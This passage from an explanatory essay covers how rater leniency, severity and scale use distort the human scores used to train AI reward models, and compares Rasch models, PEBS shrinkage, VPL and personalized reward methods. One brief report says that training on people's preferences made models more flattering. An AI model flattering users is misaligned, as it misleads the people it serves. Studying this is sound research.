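Two raters had scored the same summary in only 371 cases. Their agreement, on a measure where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, ranged from 0.31 for coherence to 0.50 for accuracy. These figures are low partly because so many scores were 7, and agreement beyond chance is hard to show when most scores are the same. On accuracy, the two raters gave the same score 68.5% of the time. But the raters also differed in how they used the scale. Three were fairly consistently lenient, three others were severe, and one of the severe raters also kept to the middle of the scale.

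The main weakness of the analysis is that it fitted a separate model, with its own zero point, for each of the 19 systems. Suppose two systems are equally good, but the first system's raters all have a severity of 0 and the second's all have a severity of 1. Because the second system's raters are equally severe, its data can't reveal that they are harsher than the first system's. If the program sets the average severity to 0 in each model, as is common, the second system's quality comes out one logit too low, which is the error the correction is supposed to remove. The scores are comparable only if average rater severity is the same for every system, or if something else links the models. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish do not explain what makes the scores comparable.

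Separate models for each system also have very few links between raters. The 371 summaries with two raters amount to about 20 per system, which is hardly enough to place 15 raters on one scale. The researchers argue that raters are also linked because they scored different summaries of the same article, but a model of one system cannot use that link. This may be why the same rater's estimated severity varied so much from system to system.

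It is also unclear why severity would have distorted the raw ranking. Most raters scored all 19 summaries of each article they saw, so a harsh rater would have lowered every system's average by a similar amount. Uneven coverage and the crowding of scores at 7 could each explain some of the change in ranking. But one of the two human-feedback systems had already moved up to just below T5 in a model that didn't correct for raters.

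The researchers tried a single model with a term for each system, but the program could not estimate it. Each summary belongs to only one system, so the model can't separate the system's effect on quality from the summary's. The Winsteps page describes the same problem with students and their gender. Its suggested solution is to leave gender out of the model, estimate each student's ability and average the results by gender. An analyst could do the same with summaries and systems, which would give each rater one severity for all 19 systems. Until someone does this, the new ranking is weak evidence that human feedback produced the best summaries.

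### When severity changes

The standard model gives each rater one severity for every criterion, every output and the whole project, and assumes that all raters are equally consistent. Mignemi, Martinková and Paganin (2026), in *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model*, relax all of these assumptions. With the symbols used above, their model is

$$\log \frac{P_{nijk}}{P_{nij(k-1)}} = \phi_{ij}\,(\theta_n - \varepsilon_{ni} - \rho_{ij} - \eta_{nj} - \tau_{jk} - \gamma_{ik})$$

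Severity ρ now depends on the criterion, so a rater can be harsh about accuracy and generous about style. The slope φ depends on both the rater and the criterion. The term ε lets an output be unusually strong or weak on one criterion. Both raters and criteria have their own thresholds (τ and γ).

The term η is how much harsher or kinder a rater is to one particular output. It corresponds roughly to the disagreement term in the earlier equation, such as Cara's 20-point objection to answer 1. The model can estimate η because each rater scores an output on several criteria, and an objection to the whole output lowers all of those scores. But a halo effect would look the same, so a large η doesn't show whether the rater had a good reason.

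The dynamic version also uses the order of the ratings. It lets a rater's severity toward one output depend on the quality of the previous output, which would capture the contrast and assimilation effects that psychologists find in the laboratory. It also lets the slope change gradually, as it might if a rater learned the task or grew tired. Other models let severity drift over time. A company can use these models only if it records the order in which each rater saw the outputs.

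If a model lets Ann's severity drift between morning and afternoon, it in effect treats her as two raters, and it can compare them only through outputs that connect the two sessions. Estimating the extra terms also takes more data. Mignemi and colleagues warn that projects with only a few raters can't reliably estimate how severity is distributed among raters in general, and they recommend making assumptions about each rater instead.

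A more flexible model can also have several solutions that fit equally well. Han, Adıgüzel and Carpenter (2024), in *Crowdsourcing with Difficulty*, study yes-or-no questions with a right answer, such as whether a dental X-ray shows early decay. Their model estimates how often each rater correctly says yes and correctly says no, and allows some X-rays to be harder than others. Without a further restriction, such models typically have two solutions, one in which the raters are mostly right and another in which the true answers are reversed and the raters are mostly wrong. Han and colleagues rule out the second by requiring every rater to do better than chance. This assumption is sensible for dentists, but it can't be proved from the ratings.

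## What happens when the correction is built into a reward model?

A Rasch model corrects scores that a company already has, but a reward model also has to score answers that no rater has seen. Raj's method, PEBS (per-rater empirical-Bayes shrinkage), adds a correction for each rater to a finished reward model without retraining it. It corrects only for offsets and slopes. Other methods learn a fuller description of each rater, which can also capture differences of opinion.

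### How PEBS works

The developer first trains one reward model on everybody's choices. Raj fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on 26,876 comparisons from PRISM, the dataset of scored chats. It picked the preferred answer in 64% of pairs from people whose choices it had not trained on.

PEBS then fits a straight line for each rater, from the reward model's score to the score that the rater gave:

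$$s_{ji} = \alpha_j r_i + \beta_j + \varepsilon_{ji}$$

Here s is rater *j*'s score for answer *i*, r is the reward model's score for that answer, α and β are the rater's slope and offset, and ε is the residual.

A line through six scattered points can be far off, so PEBS then applies shrinkage, which pulls each rater's slope and offset toward the average of all raters. The weight on the rater's own estimate is

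$$\omega = \frac{\text{variance between raters}}{\text{variance between raters} + \text{sampling variance}}$$

The sampling variance is how much the estimate would vary by chance if the same rater scored a different handful of answers.

Suppose raters' true offsets have a variance of 100 and a single rating has a noise variance of 400. An offset estimated from 4 ratings has a sampling variance of 400/4 = 100, so the weight is 100/(100 + 100), or one half. If a rater seems to be 20 points more lenient than average, PEBS corrects for 10 of them and puts the rest down to chance. With more ratings, it trusts the rater's own estimate more:

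| Ratings | Sampling variance | Weight | Correction for an apparent offset of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | 0.20 | 4 |
| 4 | 100 | 0.50 | 10 |
| 16 | 25 | 0.80 | 16 |
| 100 | 4 | 0.96 | 19.2 |

Correcting for only half of the apparent offset makes sense because very lenient raters are rare. An apparent offset of 20 after four ratings more likely comes from a moderately lenient rater whose ratings happened to run high than from a rater who really is 20 points too generous. In this example, the expected squared error in a rater's offset is 100 with either no correction or the full correction, and 50 with half the correction.

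With Cortes and Lawrence's variances for conference reviewers, shrinkage would give an offset estimated from three other papers a weight of about 0.22. This would lower the variance of the error due to offsets from 0.24 to 0.19, whereas the full correction would raise it to 0.85.

In PRISM, Raj estimated a variance of 115.7 for the offsets (a standard deviation of about 11 points) and a noise standard deviation of 23.5 points. The weight on a rater's own offset therefore reaches one half at about five ratings. The raters in the analysis had between 6 and 144 ratings each, so their weights ranged from 0.56 to 0.97.

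A slope's sampling variance also depends on how widely the reward model's scores vary among the answers the rater saw. Halving that spread quadruples the sampling variance. PEBS therefore pulls the estimated slope of a rater who saw only mediocre answers strongly toward the average.

The offsets in PRISM reflect more than leniency, since raters asked different questions. Raj trained the reward model with a term that pushes the two scores in each pair to add up to about zero, so its scores could easily fail to reflect that all the models answered one rater's questions well. PEBS would then count that rater's high scores as part of the rater's offset. This does no harm when predicting the same rater's next score, but it would matter to anyone using the offsets to judge the raters.

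### How much PEBS improves predictions

Raj tested whether PEBS could predict scores it had not used to fit the lines, for 1,394 PRISM raters. The error in this table is the root mean squared error, a typical miss in points on the 100-point scale:

| Method | Error | Change |
|---|---|---|
| One line for all raters | 25.52 | – |
| A separate line for each rater | 23.73 | −7.02% |
| Separate lines with shrinkage (PEBS) | 23.33 | −8.58% |

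PEBS reduced the typical error by about two points, leaving an error of more than 23 points. Most of the remaining error is noise or opinion, which no linear correction could remove. Shrinkage accounts for only 0.4 points of the improvement, though it matters more for raters with few ratings.

Almost all of the gain comes from correcting offsets, which alone reduced the error by 7.46%, while correcting slopes alone reduced it by 0.74%. The gain from offsets appeared even when Raj shuffled the reward model's scores so that they carried no information. So PEBS mostly learns that people who have given high scores tend to keep giving them.

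The 8.58% gain is also somewhat inflated, because the test could use some scores from a conversation to predict others from the same conversation. When Raj held out whole conversations, the gain fell to 5.88%, and offsets alone gave 4.70%. Fitting the lines to each rater's earlier scores and predicting the later ones gave a gain of 7.55%, which suggests that most of what PEBS learned about raters lasted at least through data collection.

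PEBS needs about five ratings from a rater before it beats a single line for everyone, while separate lines without shrinkage need about 20. At around three ratings, PEBS does worse than the single line. With the right weights, shrinkage should never do harm on average, so three ratings are presumably too few to estimate the weights well. Raj recommends using the single line until a rater has given five ratings.

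Even with more ratings, PEBS made predictions worse for 392 of the 1,394 raters, or 28%. Raj links this to the rare raters whose habits really are extreme, but even for them, an individual correction should usually be better than none. In the example with four ratings, a rater with a true offset of 20 gets a correction of 10 on average, which is too small but still helps. For a perfectly average rater, any correction is a mistake, typically of about 5 points. Some of the 28% must also be due to chance, because the test had only a few scores for many raters.

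Extreme raters have a different problem because their correction depends on how many ratings they have given. If two people have a true offset of 20 points, the one with 100 ratings would keep less than 1 point of leniency after the correction, and the one with 4 ratings would keep 10. If people from small countries or minority groups give fewer ratings, PEBS will correct their habits less completely. Raj recommends checking for this.

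A company would still need individual ratings even if it grouped people by personal characteristics. Of six characteristics, including age, education and region, only gender was reliably related to raters' offsets, and it explained less than 2% of the variation.

### Where PEBS fails

On the harm ratings in PluriHarms, PEBS reduced the error by 9.66%. But correcting only the offsets or only the slopes made predictions worse. Raj concludes that the two corrections must be made together. The result is still strange, because raters' averages in that dataset have a standard deviation of about 14 points, so knowing a rater's average should help by itself.

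PEBS did much worse in some tests with HelpSteer2, a dataset whose published scores don't identify individual raters. Raj instead treated its five criteria, such as coherence and verbosity, as if they were five raters. Four language models learned to predict either the coherence scores or the verbosity scores, and Raj then measured how much PEBS improved predictions of coherence:

| Language model | After training on coherence | After training on verbosity |
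|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-medium (14 billion parameters) | +42% | +43% |
| Mistral-Small (22 billion) | +20%, not significant | +42% |
| Yi-1.5 (34 billion) | −110% | +43% |
| Llama-3 (8 billion) | −171% | +43% |

A gain of −171% means the error was 2.7 times as large. The two models that failed gave nearly the same score to every answer. A slope fitted to such scores is very unstable, because a tiny change in the model's score corresponds to a large change in the rating. With only five "raters", the estimate of the variance between them is also very rough, so the shrinkage weights may be wrong.

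These failures are weak evidence about human raters. On real people's scores in PRISM and PluriHarms, PEBS reduced the error with all three reward models that Raj tried, including a Llama model. But the failures show that a developer should check how widely a reward model's scores vary before fitting lines to them.

PEBS also barely helped with MultiPref, in which people choose among five degrees of preference. Raj had derived a formula to forecast the gain from a small pilot, and its forecasts were accurate to within 0.2 percentage points for four datasets of the kind PEBS was designed for. For MultiPref, the forecast gain was 18.0%, but the actual gain was 0.5%. A straight line with bell-curve noise describes ordered categories poorly, since the steps between categories may differ in size. A Rasch model is a more natural choice because it estimates those steps as thresholds.

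### Why the order of answers stays the same

If a rater's slope is positive, PEBS can't change which of two answers the rater is predicted to prefer, because multiplying by a positive number and adding a constant preserves order. For example, if the reward model gives two answers 2 and 1, Ann's line (offset 50, slope 10) turns these into 70 and 60, and Ben's (offset 20, slope 15) turns them into 50 and 35. Only one of the 1,394 PRISM raters had a negative slope after shrinkage, and the share of pairs ranked correctly was 68.34% with and without PEBS.

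The correction does change the gap between the two answers, to 10 points for Ann and 15 for Ben. A larger gap makes training favor the better answer more strongly, as in the earlier example of cooking and legal questions.

A rater's offset cancels when one answer's score is subtracted from another's, so the correction that improved score predictions most has no effect on comparisons between answers. PEBS still reduced the average Bradley–Terry loss on pairs of answers by 5.7%. The loss on the median pair hardly changed, and a minority of raters accounted for the gain. Raj describes these raters as having unusual offsets, but because offsets cancel, the improvement should come from their slopes.

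Offsets matter more when a developer trains on scores directly or uses a threshold to sort answers into good and bad. The developer would then invert each rater's line by subtracting the offset from the score and dividing by the slope. Ann's 70 and Ben's 50 for answer 3 both become 2, so a common threshold would treat them alike.

### Two tests of training

Raj tested the effect on reinforcement learning by training a 7-billion-parameter language model. Training with the uncorrected reward collapsed once the model had moved a certain distance from its starting version, but training with the PEBS reward did not. A separate judge also scored the PEBS-trained model's answers 2.16 points higher. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show that corrections for individual raters were necessary. PEBS could have stabilized training by giving the reward better-sized gaps, even if it had applied the same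 slope to everyone.

In the other test, Raj used the corrected reward to relabel which answer in each pair was better, then trained new models on those labels with DPO. Accuracy on pairs from people outside the training data rose by 8.8 percentage points for a Llama model (one run) and 12.9 points for a Mistral model (average of seven runs).

These gains are large but hard to attribute to PEBS. Because the correction preserves order, the uncorrected reward model would have ranked the same response higher in almost every pair, unless the relabeling also depended on the size of the score gap. The new labels differ from the old ones mainly where the reward model's ranking differed from the rater's choice. The improvement may therefore come from replacing inconsistent human labels with more consistent model labels. Relabeling the same pairs with the uncorrected reward model would be a simple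 way to test this.

### Learning a representation of each rater

Ann ranks answer 1 above answer 2 and Cara ranks them the other way round, so no straight line can turn Ann's ranking into Cara's. To predict Cara's choices, a reward model needs some information about her opinions. In *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024) proposed a way to infer such information from a few of a rater's comparisons.

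In their method, VPL, an encoder reads several comparisons by one rater and turns them into a list of numbers, *z*, that represents the rater. The reward model takes in *z* along with the answer, so it can give the same answer different scores for different raters. These personal scores replace the shared ones in the Bradley–Terry formula.

VPL trains both parts together. The numbers have no preset meaning, and the encoder learns to produce whatever values help predict the rater's other choices. It outputs a range of plausible values for *z* rather than a single one, and a penalty keeps that range close to a standard bell curve unless the comparisons justify moving it. This works a little like shrinkage, since it discourages large adjustments based on a few choices.

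Poddar and colleagues noticed that VPL learned rewards on very different scales for different raters. If someone always picks the more detailed answer, the model can keep improving its fit to that person's choices by widening the reward gap between detailed and brief answers. A system trained for many people at once then gets a much stronger signal from some of them than from others.

To fix this, they replaced the reward with the average probability that the rater would prefer the answer to other answers in the data. Suppose one rater's rewards for three answers are 2, 1 and 0, and another's are 8, 4 and 0, so the gap between the best and worst answers is four times as large for the second rater. After the change, the values are 0.81, 0.50 and 0.19 for the first rater and 0.99, 0.50 and 0.01 for the second, so the second rater's gap is only 1.6 times as large.

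In a simulated maze, this method worked better than dividing each rater's rewards by their average, which ruined training, or by their maximum. The experiment did not involve language models. The method has the same drawback as the percentiles in pooled comparisons, because an answer that a rater finds disastrous can't score much lower than one that always loses narrowly.

Poddar and colleagues tested VPL on language with simulated raters. They took answers that already had scores for several qualities, and had one simulated rater always choose the more helpful answer and another the more honest one. They dropped the pairs on which the two agreed. A single reward model was 50% accurate, no better than guessing, while VPL was 75% accurate. With four simulated raters, the figures were 53% and 61%. This shows that VPL can find strong differences of opinion, but real people agree far more often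 and choose less consistently.

### The successors to VPL

VPL can also learn to ignore the rater. In *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kim and Kim (2026) found that with four types of constructed rater, the encoder produced the same numbers for every rater in every setting they tried. The reward model could explain most choices from the answers alone, so training did not require it to use *z*.

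To remedy this, they invented a counterpart for each rater by swapping the chosen and rejected answers in every comparison. They then trained the encoder to give the rater and the counterpart opposite representations, which it can't do if it gives every rater the same representation. Accuracy rose to 62%, compared with 57% for both VPL and a single reward model. *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback* (2026) reports another failure in simulated robot tasks, where VPL's encoder stopped producing valid numbers.

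Results on real raters are less impressive. *One Adapts to Any* (2026) compared several methods on 1,287 people from PRISM, with about six conversations each. A single reward model for everyone ranked 64.4% of pairs correctly, and VPL ranked 64.3%. The paper's own method, Meta Reward Modeling, learns shared initial settings that work well for each person after a small adjustment. It reached 65.3%, but it started from a newer reward model. With the older one it reached 64.9%, half a percentage point above the single model.

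The largest published gain on PRISM comes from *P-GenRM*, by Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) of Alibaba's Qwen team. Their reward model represents each rater with a readable description, which it writes based on the rater's past choices. It turns this description into a list of weighted criteria for the question at hand and scores the answers against those criteria. The model can also write several sets of criteria and average the scores, or borrow criteria from similar raters.

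| Test | One reward model for everyone | VPL | Newer method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four constructed types (Kim and Kim) | 57.4% | 57.1% | 62.2% |
| PRISM (*One Adapts to Any*) | 64.4% | 64.3% | 65.3% |
| PRISM, selected raters (*P-GenRM*) | 63.3% | 58.3% | 65.3%, or 68.1% with extra scoring |

Each row uses different test pairs, so the percentages are comparable only within a row. P-GenRM's test used data that earlier researchers had filtered for people with distinctive preferences, which favors personalization. P-GenRM also generates written reasoning before it scores, while the single reward model doesn't, so the reasoning could account for part of P-GenRM's lead.

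P-GenRM seems to benefit from information about the individual rater. When it relied only on criteria from eight similar raters, its accuracy on PRISM fell to 57.7%. In Raj's comparison, which held out whole conversations, P-GenRM reduced the error in predicted scores by 8.13%, compared with 5.88% for PEBS. P-GenRM needs more computation for each answer than PEBS, which only multiplies and adds.

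A model may not need comparisons from each person if it has a written description of them. In tests on product reviews, *Rethinking Personalized Generation* (2026) found that a model given only a summary of a user's past reviews did about as well as VPL, which needed that user's labeled preferences.

### Does knowing the rater help at all?

A personalized reward model can beat an older one even if its personal part contributes nothing. To check for this, *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* by Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026) splits each rater's reward into a shared part and a part specific to that rater. Setting the specific part to zero shows how much it contributes.

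The correction didn't measurably improve accuracy. On Community Alignment, a large dataset of comparisons from five countries, the full model was 3 percentage points more accurate than the reward model it started from. But removing the part for each rater changed its accuracy by less than a tenth of a point, and this part didn't help even for people with at least 250 comparisons. When the researchers adapted the model to new people using five comparisons from each, accuracy fell by 1.2 points. The parts for individual raters didn't help on PRISM either.

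The simplest version of the model multiplies the shared reward by a single number for each rater, called the slope. The slope can change the order of answers only if it is negative, which happened in 13 of 1,000 cases. The version for comparisons therefore confirms what PEBS showed for scores, that a rater's slope is almost no help in predicting which answer the rater will choose.

Eldagla and colleagues also checked whether their method could have found individual preferences. They altered the PRISM data so that two groups of raters had opposite tastes, and accuracy rose from 54% to 83%. The method can therefore detect strong differences with the amount of data PRISM has for each person. It could still have missed weaker preferences, or ones the underlying reward model doesn't represent well.

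Their work also gives a reason to distrust some earlier results. LoRe, which Bose and co-authors introduced in 2025, describes each rater as a mixture of a few shared reward functions. Its published code stored the preferred answer as plain text but the rejected one as a list, with brackets and quotation marks, so the reward model could pick the preferred answer from the formatting alone. After Eldagla and colleagues fixed this, LoRe's accuracy fell from about 98% to 59%.

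In the most direct test, *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) invited 530 PRISM raters back after two years to chat with four models without knowing which was which. One model had trained on everybody's preferences together, and another had also learned a representation of each participant. The other two were standard models, one of which had a description of the participant in its instructions.

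People preferred both models trained on PRISM preferences to the other two, but the version with individual representations was only marginally better than the pooled one. Kirk and colleagues point out that a pooled model can already adapt to people through the questions they ask, since people who ask about similar things may like similar answers. Participants' tastes may also have changed in two years. Training on their preferences made the models wordier and more flattering, so a model that fits people's ratings better isn't necessarily better for them.

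On this evidence, a developer with a few dozen ratings per person should expect little from a learned representation, unless the raters have strongly opposed tastes. PEBS needs far fewer resources and predicts scores better, but the developer shouldn't expect it to improve a model trained only on choices.

### What large developers are known to do

None of this research shows whether the reward models behind any large developer's products correct for how raters use the scale. An abstract of Raj's work calls the single line for all raters the "production" baseline, which suggests that companies pool their raters. But another version of the paper omits that word, so the label is weak evidence of what companies do.

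Alibaba's researchers have worked on reward models for individual people, as in P-GenRM, but a research paper isn't evidence that a product uses the method. Kirk and colleagues write that commercial chatbots usually adapt to a user by adding information about that user to the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before a conversation. This changes how a trained model answers but doesn't correct for leniency in the ratings used to train it.

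Outsiders can't check for themselves without records of who gave each score. HelpSteer2 doesn't include these records, so nobody outside the project can fit a line for each rater.

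## When can a scale difference be told apart from a real disagreement?

Fitting a line for each rater shows how that rater's scores differ from other people's, but not why. Someone whose scores run low may just prefer low numbers, or may think the answers are bad. Ratings alone cannot show which is true, however many a company collects. Other evidence can help, but each kind requires its own assumption.

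### Two explanations for the same scores

In symbols, the rating equation is

$$x_{ij} = o_j + s_j q_i + d_{ij} + e_{ij}$$

where x is rater *j*'s score for output *i*, o and s are the rater's offset and slope, q is the output's quality, d is the rater's disagreement about that output, and e is noise. Now add any constant *c* to the rater's offset and subtract it from all of that rater's disagreements:

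$$(o_j + c) + s_j q_i + (d_{ij} - c) + e_{ij} = x_{ij}$$

A rater with an offset of 40 and no disagreements gives exactly the same scores as a rater with an offset of 50 who thinks every output is 10 points worse than other people do, because the second rater's higher offset cancels their lower opinion. This is true of each score separately, so collecting more scores doesn't help to tell the two raters apart.

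The same trick works for slopes. Add *k* to the slope and subtract *k* times the quality from each disagreement:

$$o_j + (s_j + k)\,q_i + (d_{ij} - k q_i) + e_{ij} = x_{ij}$$

The original example specified that Ben shared Ann's opinions but had a lower offset and a steeper slope. He would give the same four scores (80, 65, 50 and 35) if he used the scale exactly as Ann does but his opinion of the answers was lower than hers, by 10 points for the best and 25 for the worst.

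Any method that reports a rater's severity has to rely on an assumption to separate a scale difference from a real disagreement. The usual assumption is that each rater's disagreements average zero. Mignemi and colleagues, for instance, let a rater be harsher or kinder to particular outputs, but they assume that these biases follow a bell curve centered on zero. If a rater is harsh to everything, they therefore count the average harshness as severity, even if the rater sincerely believes that all the outputs are worse.

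The usual assumption when estimating slopes is that a rater's disagreements are unrelated to quality. Cara's opinions violate this assumption. Her disagreements with the shared view of the four answers (−20, 10, 10 and 0) average zero, but the −20 falls on the best answer, so fitting a straight line gave her a slope of 4 when her real slope was 10.

Assuming a zero average is sensible when the outputs vary enough that a rater's objections apply to only some of them, but much less so when all the answers come from similar chatbots. If those chatbots all hedge, flatter the user and run too long, a rater who dislikes these habits will mark every answer down, and the model will treat that opinion as a scale difference and remove it.

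In their work on happiness surveys, Benjamin and colleagues call this ambiguity the "fundamental identification problem" of scale use.

### When two raters disagree about the order

Ann and Cara rank answers 1 and 2 in opposite orders, which a difference in scale use can't explain. Reversed orders are the clearest sign of real disagreement, but only if the scores contain no noise.

Noise often causes raters who agree to score two answers in opposite orders. Suppose two raters both think one answer is 10 points better than another, and each of their scores includes noise with a standard deviation of 10 points. Each rater then has a 24% chance of scoring the pair in the wrong order, and the two raters contradict each other 36% of the time. If each rater scored both answers four times and averaged the results, they would still contradict each other about 14% of the time.

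Benjamin and colleagues note that nobody can test whether two individuals share a ranking without strong assumptions about how people make errors. They had this problem even with questions that have an intended order. They showed people sets of three items, such as three circles of different darkness, and designed each set to have a low, a middle and a high item. People's scores matched the intended order in only 68.4% of cases.

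Groups are easier to compare than individuals because the noise in individual scores averages out. If two groups of 25 raters scored the two answers above and all the raters shared the same opinion, the groups' average scores would put the answers in opposite orders less than once in 2,000 tries. So a reversal between the average scores of doctors and laypeople is much better evidence of real disagreement than a reversal between one doctor and one layperson.

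Even a reliable reversal may come from the wording of the task. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that "helpful" can mean informative to one rater, emotionally supportive to another and actionable to a third. Two raters might rank the answers in the same order if asked about each of these qualities separately. A clearer question would resolve this real difference in what they are judging, but not a difference in values.

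Raters can rank answers in the same order and still disagree about how good they are. Ben's ranking of the four answers would match Ann's whether he is a severe rater or thinks less of all four than she does, so we can't tell from the rankings which is true.

### When a change in spacing reverses an average

A shared ranking also does not determine how far apart the points on the scale are. Suppose ten raters score two systems from 1 to 5. System A gets ten 3s, and system B gets four 2s and six 5s. B's average is higher, at 3.8 against 3. But if a 2 means that the answer contains a serious error and a 3 means that it is acceptable, the step between them may be much larger than the others. If the five scores are really worth 0, 1, 8, 9 and 10, A's average is higher, at 8 against 6.4.

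Bond and Lang (2019), in *The sad truth about happiness scales*, made this argument about surveys in which people choose between answers such as "very happy" and "not too happy". They concluded that the conditions for ranking two groups' average happiness without further assumptions are unlikely ever to hold. Researchers often assume that happiness follows a bell curve within each group, but that assumption is open to dispute, and it settles the ranking only if both groups have exactly the same spread. Bond and Lang reversed the standard results in all nine prominent research topics they examined, using transformations of the happiness scale that they considered plausible.

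Changing the spacing between scores can't reverse every lead. Suppose system B's share of scores at or above each of 2, 3, 4 and 5 is at least as large as system A's, and is larger for at least one of them. Then B's average is higher under any spacing that gives better scores a higher value. In the example, neither system meets this condition, because B has more 5s but A has more scores of 3 or above. The condition still ignores differences among answers that get the same score, which can be large on a five-point scale.

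Kaiser and Lepinteur (2026), in *Measuring the Unmeasurable?*, measured how serious the problem is in practice. In their experiments, people used the points on the scale as if they were close to evenly spaced. They then re-ran the analyses of 73 papers on well-being from leading economics journals. About 25% of the results could change sign under a plausible spacing, and about 60% could if any spacing was allowed. But of the results significant at the 0.1% level, roughly 95% stayed significant at the 5% level under any spacing. The relative size of two effects could change easily, even when neither effect could change sign.

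If AI ratings behave like well-being surveys, a large lead for one system is probably real. But a company should be much more careful about concluding that its new model improved twice as much at law as at programming.

Comparing medians avoids the problem. B's median is 5 and A's is 3, and changing the spacing between scores never changes which is higher. However, the median ignores B's four bad answers, which may be what the company most needs to know about.

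### A rater who is strict only about medical advice

A habit with numbers should affect every topic, while an opinion may affect only one. Suppose Eva and Finn each score answers on four topics, and an analyst compares their scores with the average of other raters' scores for the same answers:

| Topic | Eva | Finn |
|---|---|---|
| Cooking | −10 | 0 |
| Travel | −10 | 0 |
| Programming | −10 | 0 |
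| Medicine | −10 | −40 |
| Average | −10 | −10 |

A model with one severity for each rater adds 10 points to all of Eva's and Finn's scores. Eva's scores then match the other raters' scores. But Finn's medical scores are still 30 points below everyone else's, and his other scores, which matched before the correction, are now 10 points above. If the medical answers leave out important warnings, the correction has also weakened Finn's useful objection to them.

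Psychometricians call Finn's pattern differential rater functioning, in which a rater's severity changes with the topic, group or type of item. An analyst can look for it by estimating each rater's severity separately for each topic and checking whether the estimates differ by more than chance. If Finn's individual differences from other raters have a standard deviation of 20 points, his average difference over 25 medical answers has a standard error of 4 points, so a gap of 40 is very unlikely to be chance. But an analyst who checks 100 raters on 20 topics should expect about 100 false alarms at the usual 5% level.

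The pattern makes a difference of opinion likely, but the rating equation still allows another explanation. Finn's scores would be the same if Finn were 40 points more severe than other raters on everything but also liked the answers on cooking, travel and programming 40 points more than they did. One unusual opinion about medicine is a simpler explanation than three about unrelated subjects, which is a good reason to prefer it but not proof. Eva's scores are even less informative, because she may use low numbers or may dislike something that all chatbots do.

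Differences in slope can also look like a topic-specific opinion. Ben falls further below Ann on bad answers than on good ones. If the cooking answers were all as good as answer 1 and the medical answers all as bad as answer 4, Ben would look much stricter about medicine, even if he agreed with Ann about everything. The analyst should compare answers of similar quality across topics.

On Benjamin and colleagues' 0–100 scale, many demographic groups had nearly the same average on questions that scored about 70 overall, but their averages differed more on questions that scored about 55. Benjamin and colleagues also estimate that only about three-fifths of the variation in scale use is common to all the questions they asked. The rest is specific to the kind of question, so a person can use numbers differently for medicine and cooking without holding unusual views on either.

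Sachdeva and Boudol found differences of this kind in language models that rated social media comments. When they built a scale from the models' ratings alone, the questions about respect, insults and attacks were spaced much as they were on the human scale. The questions about dehumanization, violence and genocide were much further apart, which suggests that the models needed stronger evidence before agreeing with them. A single severity value for each model would not show this difference. The two scales still ranked the comments very similarly, with a correlation of 0.92, so the difference hardly matters to someone who only needs the order.

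Researchers disagree about what to do with such patterns. In the Rasch tradition that Sachdeva and Boudol follow, a rater's severity should be the same whatever they are judging. If it isn't, the analyst should investigate the rater, the question or the concept instead of adjusting the model until it fits. Mignemi and colleagues add terms to the model to account for the pattern. Their approach uses the data more fully, but an analyst who reads only the corrected scores might never learn that Finn had a problem with the medical answers.

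A topic-specific difference is worth investigating because it can have several causes. Finn may be a doctor who spots errors that others miss, he may think chatbots should not give medical advice at all, or he may be comparing the answers with his own doctor's. The difference could also have nothing to do with opinions, as with the models whose severity changed when the questions came in reverse order. Asking him is probably the quickest way to find out.

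### Scoring the same answer again

Having a rater score the same answer again separates noise from lasting differences. If Cara scores answer 1 at 70 and then at 95, her objection may have been a passing mood, but if her scores stay near 70, it is probably real. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 10 points. A single score 20 points below what Ann's scale would predict is then two standard deviations from the prediction, but an average of four such scores is four standard deviations away, because averaging four scores halves the noise.

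However, a rater's severity and opinions both persist, so repeating the ratings can't separate them. Ben would give answer 3 about 50 every time under either explanation of his scores. Ghafouri and colleagues similarly point out that someone who always reads "helpful" as "informative" will give perfectly stable scores, so a consistency check won't reveal that other raters are answering a different question. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest comparing how groups respond to different items, or interviewing raters about how they understand the criteria.

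The interval between the two scores matters too. In Benjamin and colleagues' survey, nearly 90% of the variation in people's slopes persisted when they answered again after a median of seven weeks, but only about half of the variation in offsets did. A company that asks raters to score the same answers again after two months may therefore mistake a changed offset for noise. If it asks them again after an hour, they may repeat their first scores from memory.

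### Fixed examples that everyone rates

To separate differences in what people are reporting from differences in how they use the scale, survey researchers ask everyone to rate the same fictional cases. King, Murray and colleagues (2004) call these cases anchoring vignettes in *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research*. To show why self-reports need such a check, the paper quotes the economist Amartya Sen, who noted that the state of Kerala had India's highest longevity but also, by a wide margin, its highest rate of reported illness.

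In one test, King and colleagues asked 430 people in China and 551 in Mexico how much say they had in getting the government to deal with issues that mattered to them. They answered on a five-point scale from no say to unlimited say. They then rated five fictional people who lacked clean drinking water. The five ranged from Alison, whose neighbors were about to vote in a candidate who had promised to fix the problem, to Moses, who could not vote and suffered in silence.

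In the raw answers, Chinese respondents reported more political influence than Mexican respondents, who had recently voted their ruling party out of office. The result reversed when King and colleagues recorded where each person's self-rating fell relative to their ratings of the vignette characters, for example below a character called Moses, level with him, or between him and the next character. About 40% of the Chinese respondents had rated their own influence below that of Moses. The method uses only the order of each person's answers, so the spacing of the scale doesn't matter.

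If the scores are continuous and the scale is a straight line, two vignettes are enough. A person's true position is

$$\mu = \frac{y - z_1}{z_2 - z_1}$$

where y is the person's rating of their own situation, and z₁ and z₂ are their ratings of the lower and higher vignettes. This puts the lower vignette at 0 and the higher one at 1 for everyone. Both the offset and the slope cancel out.

A company could do the same with fixed answers that every rater scores. Take answers 4 and 1 from the earlier example as the low and high anchors, and use them to place answer 3:

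| Rater | Low anchor | High anchor | Answer 3 | Corrected position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 60 | 90 | 70 | 0.33 |
| Ben | 35 | 80 | 50 | 0.33 |
| Cara | 60 | 70 | 80 | 2.00 |

After the correction, Ann and Ben agree. But Cara objects to the high anchor itself, so the formula puts her rating of answer 3 twice as far above the low anchor as the high anchor is. Her corrected score is much further from Ann's than her original score was.

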